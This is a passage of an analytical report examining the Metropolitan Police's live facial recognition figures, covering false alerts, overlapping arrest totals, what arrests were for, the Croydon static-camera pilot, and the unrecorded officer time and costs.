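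Officers held Thompson for about 30 minutes. According to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), they asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he declined. Garbett writes that they let him go only after he showed them a photograph of his passport.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* says that no one has "ever been arrested as a result of a false alert". Thompson's case is consistent with this, because officers detained him without arresting him. It is also consistent with the annual report's press release, which says that officers spoke to six of the ten people falsely flagged, each for under five minutes, because those figures cover a period beginning seven months after his stop. But the absence of arrests is a weak measure of harm, because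 officers can hold someone for half an hour and threaten arrest without adding to the number of arrests.

The Met stresses that officers review every alert before acting. In 2024–25 this review may have spared four of the ten misidentified people a stop, but officers still spoke to the other six. In the Essex trials, officers judged 26 alerts credible, but identity checks confirmed only eight of them. Human review filters out some errors, but it is much less reliable than the low rate of false alerts per face scanned might suggest.

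The five-minute figure is hard to check because the deployment table does not include the length of stops. The mayor also told Garbett that police do not have to make a record when they stop and speak to someone, whether or not an alert prompted it.

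## What the arrest totals count

By April 2026 the Met had made more than 2,100 arrests using LFR since the start of 2024. It publishes a new total every few months, but the periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together.

### The running totals

| Published | Arrests | Period | Charged or cautioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 540 | 2024 so far | – |
| July 2025 | 1,035 | since the start of 2024 | 773 |
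| October 2025 | 962 | 11 September 2024 to 10 September 2025 | – |
| October 2025 | over 1,400 | no start date given | over 1,000 |
| January 2026 | over 1,700 | since the start of 2024 | – |
| April 2026 | over 2,100 | since the start of 2024 | over 1,400 |

These figures are broadly consistent. The BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* put arrests between January and early July 2025 at 457, which leaves 578 for 2024. Garbett counts 1,130 for the whole of 2025, and adding the 578 for 2024 gives 1,708, in line with the total the Met gave in January 2026.

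The Metropolitan Police published 962 arrests for the reporting year alongside a figure of 1,400, which it called "the total number of LFR arrests" without giving a start date. The larger figure fits a count from the start of 2024, and earlier years would add little because the Met had carried out only 32 deployments before then. The BBC kept the two figures separate, but Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* gave 1,400 as the arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, then gave 962 for the same period in the next sentence. Treating 1,400 as a yearly figure overstates the year's arrests by almost half.

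April's total is the most recent precise figure. In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported only "more than 2,000 arrests". If the 295 deployments up to 16 October 2026 averaged nearly five arrests each, as deployments did in 2025, they would bring the total since the start of 2024 to roughly 3,100.

### Who the "wanted criminals" are

In July 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had arrested more than 1,000 "wanted criminals", including "paedophiles, rapists and violent robbers". Those arrested included people with criminal convictions, suspects who had not been tried, and people who were not wanted until officers stopped them.

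The Met's first example, the man found with a child in breach of a court order, belongs to the last group. He was a 73-year-old registered sex offender. Cameras in Denmark Hill, south London, picked him out in January 2025 while he was with a six-year-old girl, and officers discovered the breach only after that. A judge later jailed him for two years for breaching the order and possessing an offensive weapon. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, told the BBC that officers probably would not have noticed anything wrong without the cameras.

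The other two examples differ greatly in seriousness. One was a 22-year-old robbery suspect who had attacked a man with a machete and stolen his watch. He showed officers a false passport, but they identified him and he pleaded guilty. The other was a man wanted for theft. Officers searched him and found stolen designer clothes, and he pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods and was fined £120.

These cases are good evidence that LFR can lead officers to dangerous people they would otherwise miss, but because the Met chose them, they are not a reliable guide to who is typically arrested. Of the 1,035 arrests, 93 were of registered sex offenders (9%) and more than 100 were for alleged serious violence against women and girls (about 10%). Even if these groups did not overlap, around four-fifths of the arrests were in neither, and the release does not break down the rest. At one deployment in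 Walthamstow, north-east London, police told the BBC they had made eight arrests, for offences including drugs, stalking and driving.

The 773 people charged or cautioned were 75% of those arrested. A charge is a formal accusation, and a caution is a warning given to someone who admits an offence, so neither is a conviction. None of the Met's releases gives a total number of convictions. The sentences they mention come from individual cases and range from the £120 fine to two years in prison.

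The remaining 262 arrests were not necessarily mistakes. Someone who has missed a court date may already have been charged, and someone recalled to prison has already been sentenced, so a new charge may not be needed in either case. Others may have been released or may still be under investigation. The share charged or cautioned was about 71% in October 2025 and 67% in April 2026, based on the Met's rounded totals. Recent arrests whose cases were still open may explain some of the fall.

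### What the 962 arrests were for

The Met's background notes for its annual report, reproduced by Jacques, divide the year's 962 arrests by the reason police wanted the person:

| Reason | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Wanted by the courts | 549 |
| Wanted by the Met | 347 |
| Breach of conditions, including by registered sex offenders and stalkers | 85 |
| Sum of the three | 981 |

The sum is 19 too high, and the notes do not explain why. The most likely reason is double counting, since a person can be wanted by a court in one case and by the police in another. A typing error is also possible. The discrepancy is only 2%, and people wanted by the courts are clearly the largest group.

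The table does not show how serious the alleged offences were. Someone wanted by a court may have failed to appear on a minor charge or a serious one. The Met and its critics emphasise different facts from the same annual report. The Met says that over a quarter of the arrests, more than 240, involved violence against women and girls. Garbett points out that the most common type of offence was theft, including burglary and handling stolen goods, followed by breaches of court orders and bail, and that the report lists no arrests for terrorism.

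Both claims can be right, because "violence against women and girls" covers many offence types, from harassment to rape, whereas theft is one family of offences. But Garbett overstates theft's share when she writes that the Met uses LFR "mainly" to arrest people for it, since the most common offence type need not account for a majority of arrests. The Met, in turn, overstates how serious the offences were. In January 2026, Chiswick spoke of "more than 1,700 dangerous offenders taken off London's streets" in the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. That was the number of all arrests, and in 2024 the Met had described the people arrested as wanted for offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape".

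The Met also appears to have changed which arrests it counts as relating to violence against women and girls. In July 2025 it counted just over 100 such arrests out of 1,035. In April 2026 it said they made up 24% of more than 2,100 arrests since the same starting date, or about 500. If both figures measured the same thing, nearly 40% of the arrests after July 2025 would have to be of this kind. More probably, the July figure covered only offences that the Met considered serious and the later one covered them all, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

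### What follows an alert

In the reporting year, 46% of alerts led to an arrest, and the cameras processed about 3,270 faces for each arrest. Both rates vary by borough. SW Londoner found that 62% of alerts in Hackney, east London, led to an arrest in 2025, the highest share of any borough. Campbell-Lange reported 147 arrests in Westminster, which works out at one for about every 6,800 faces, half the rate for London as a whole. Westminster's arrests per deployment were only slightly below average, so the lower rate comes mostly from its large crowds.

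Garbett compares the 1,130 arrests in 2025 with 925 people who, she writes, were stopped because of the cameras but faced no further action. She argues that each had their day disrupted and was probably embarrassed. The number of people stopped may be somewhat lower than 925, because the deployment table counts alerts rather than stops.

Big Brother Watch concluded from the annual report that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures make this likely but don't prove it. At most 896 of the 2,077 alerts (43%) led to the arrest of someone the courts or the Met already wanted. The conclusion is therefore right unless about 150 or more of the other alerts were for wanted people who got away or whom officers chose not to arrest.

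The Met responds that arrest is only one purpose of a stop. In July 2025 it said that officers often use alerts to check on people under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders and stalkers, and that these checks are "crucial" even when they find nothing wrong. In one case from the annual report's press release, officers in Lewisham checked the phone of a registered sex offender who was banned from hiding his browsing history. They found a private browsing app, and he received a 20-month sentence.

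The number of alerts that led to such checks is unclear. The Met said that officers had found a breach "21% of the time", presumably when they stopped someone with conditions. If every breach led to an arrest, the 85 breach arrests in 2024–25 would imply about 400 checks. About 320 of these would have found no breach, less than a third of the 1,115 alerts without an arrest. But at Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three (10%) in breach. At that rate, checks that found no breach would make up about two-thirds of the alerts without an arrest. A count of alerts by the reason each person was on the watchlist would show how many led to compliance checks.

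### The Croydon pilot

The Met's most detailed claim that LFR reduces crime comes from its trial of static cameras in Croydon. After three months, the Met reported more than 100 arrests in 13 deployments and a 12% fall in crime in Fairfield ward, which covers the town centre. In May 2026 it reported 173 arrests in 24 operations over the full six months, or one arrest every 35 minutes. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were down 21%.

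The arrest rate is high, averaging seven per operation, compared with fewer than five for London deployments in 2025. The Met said in January that static cameras had cut the average time to locate wanted people by more than half compared with vans. It did not define this measure, which may be the time between arrests. By that measure, a van deployment with five arrests in five or six hours averages one every 60 to 70 minutes.

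The fall in crime is much harder to credit to the cameras. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports only that the two "coincided". The Met published no figures for a similar area without static cameras, so nobody can tell how far crime would have fallen anyway. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve afterwards even if nothing is done.

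The Met had already made about 150 arrests in Croydon with LFR vans between the start of 2024 and the pilot, so the comparison is probably between one form of LFR and another. The pilot's rate of one arrest every 35 minutes also implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in total, or 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime if the people arrested were prolific local offenders. Three-quarters of those arrested in the first three months lived in Croydon, and 61% of the offences linked to arrests over the whole pilot took place there. But the Met has not shown how often the people arrested had been offending.

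Figures from elsewhere in London point both ways:

- The Public Sector Executive reported a 20% fall in neighbourhood crime in Islington, where the Met carried out no LFR deployments in 2025.
- Extra patrols and other operations in 20 hotspots in summer 2025 raised arrests by 34% and cut crime by 18%, according to a Metropolitan Police letter. Some of those operations may have included LFR, but the result suggests that more officers on the street can achieve a larger fall than Croydon's.
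- Across London, recorded sexual offences rose by 5.3% and stalking and harassment by 14.3% between 2024/25 and 2025/26, in Greater London Authority figures. Croydon's fall in violence against women and girls went against that trend, which makes it the most promising of the pilot's results. The Met gave no number of offences, though, and in an area this small a 21% change could be chance.

In January the Met promised an evaluation of the pilot's effectiveness "in the coming months". The results it released in May did not include a method, a comparison area, costs or officer hours. In June it announced the extension to the West End.

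### Would police have found them anyway?

An arrest made with LFR adds to public safety only if the person would otherwise have stayed free for longer. The Met says that those arrested "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large", and some cases support this because ordinary methods had not found the person. At Carnival in 2025, officers arrested a man whom the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. In Croydon, they arrested a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004.

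The Croydon case also shows why the time someone has been at large is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The Met put the woman first in its list of arrests, but Garbett notes that she was probably about 15 at the time of the assault, and suggests that the public might see LFR differently if they knew about such cases. A man also arrested in Croydon was wanted for a rape reported to have taken place there in November 2025, during the pilot. His arrest mattered far more, but police were presumably also looking for him in other ways. The Met could estimate the difference LFR makes by comparing how long similar wanted people stay free in areas with and without regular deployments.

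### Officer time and cost

The Met's main economic argument is that LFR makes the force more productive. Chiswick told the BBC that "money is tight" and that technology helps the force be more precise, and Rowley said in April 2026 that LFR "saves officer time, and ultimately saves money". According to the annual report, as quoted by Garbett, LFR allows more arrests than would be possible "with the same resources alone".

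This may be true, but the Met does not collect the figures needed to show it. When Garbett asked how many officers attend deployments, the force said that it could not give exact numbers because operations are "dynamic", and that it does not record the hours. The mayor told her in 2024 that "specific costs are not collated" because LFR supports wider policing operations, and that the Met had never submitted a business case for it. The only overall cost she found was a 2023 estimate of £500,000 for hardware and software, given before most of the expansion.

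The figure of "one arrest every 35 minutes" is based on how long the cameras were on and doesn't account for the number of officers present. If ten officers were present, each arrest took almost six officer-hours, and if twenty were present, almost twelve. Neither estimate includes the time needed to take someone into custody and process the case. Either could still compare well with repeated visits to a suspect's home, the alternative the Met usually cites, but the Met has published no equivalent figure for those visits.

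Results also depend on where police put the cameras and whom they are looking for. The British Transport Police trial at London stations cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

LFR accounts for a small share of the Met's arrests, though critics have understated it. Big Brother Watch put the share at 0.15% from January 2024 to July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police mark 1K arrests through live facial recognition*. With 1,035 LFR arrests, that share would mean about 690,000 arrests in London in eighteen months, which is implausibly many. If the Met made 100,000 arrests a year, to take a round number for illustration, the 1,130 LFR arrests in 2025 would be about 1%. For comparison, the summer operations in 20 hotspots had led to more than 1,300 arrests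 by 20 August 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Arrests up by a third during MPS summer crime crackdown*).

A small share of arrests could still matter if it included many of the most dangerous people. According to Campbell-Lange, the Met said in January 2026 that LFR was helping to cut London's murder rate. Homicides fell by 6.5% in 2025/26, but the arrest totals cannot show that LFR contributed, because they do not include how many of those arrested were likely to kill someone or how long they spent in custody.
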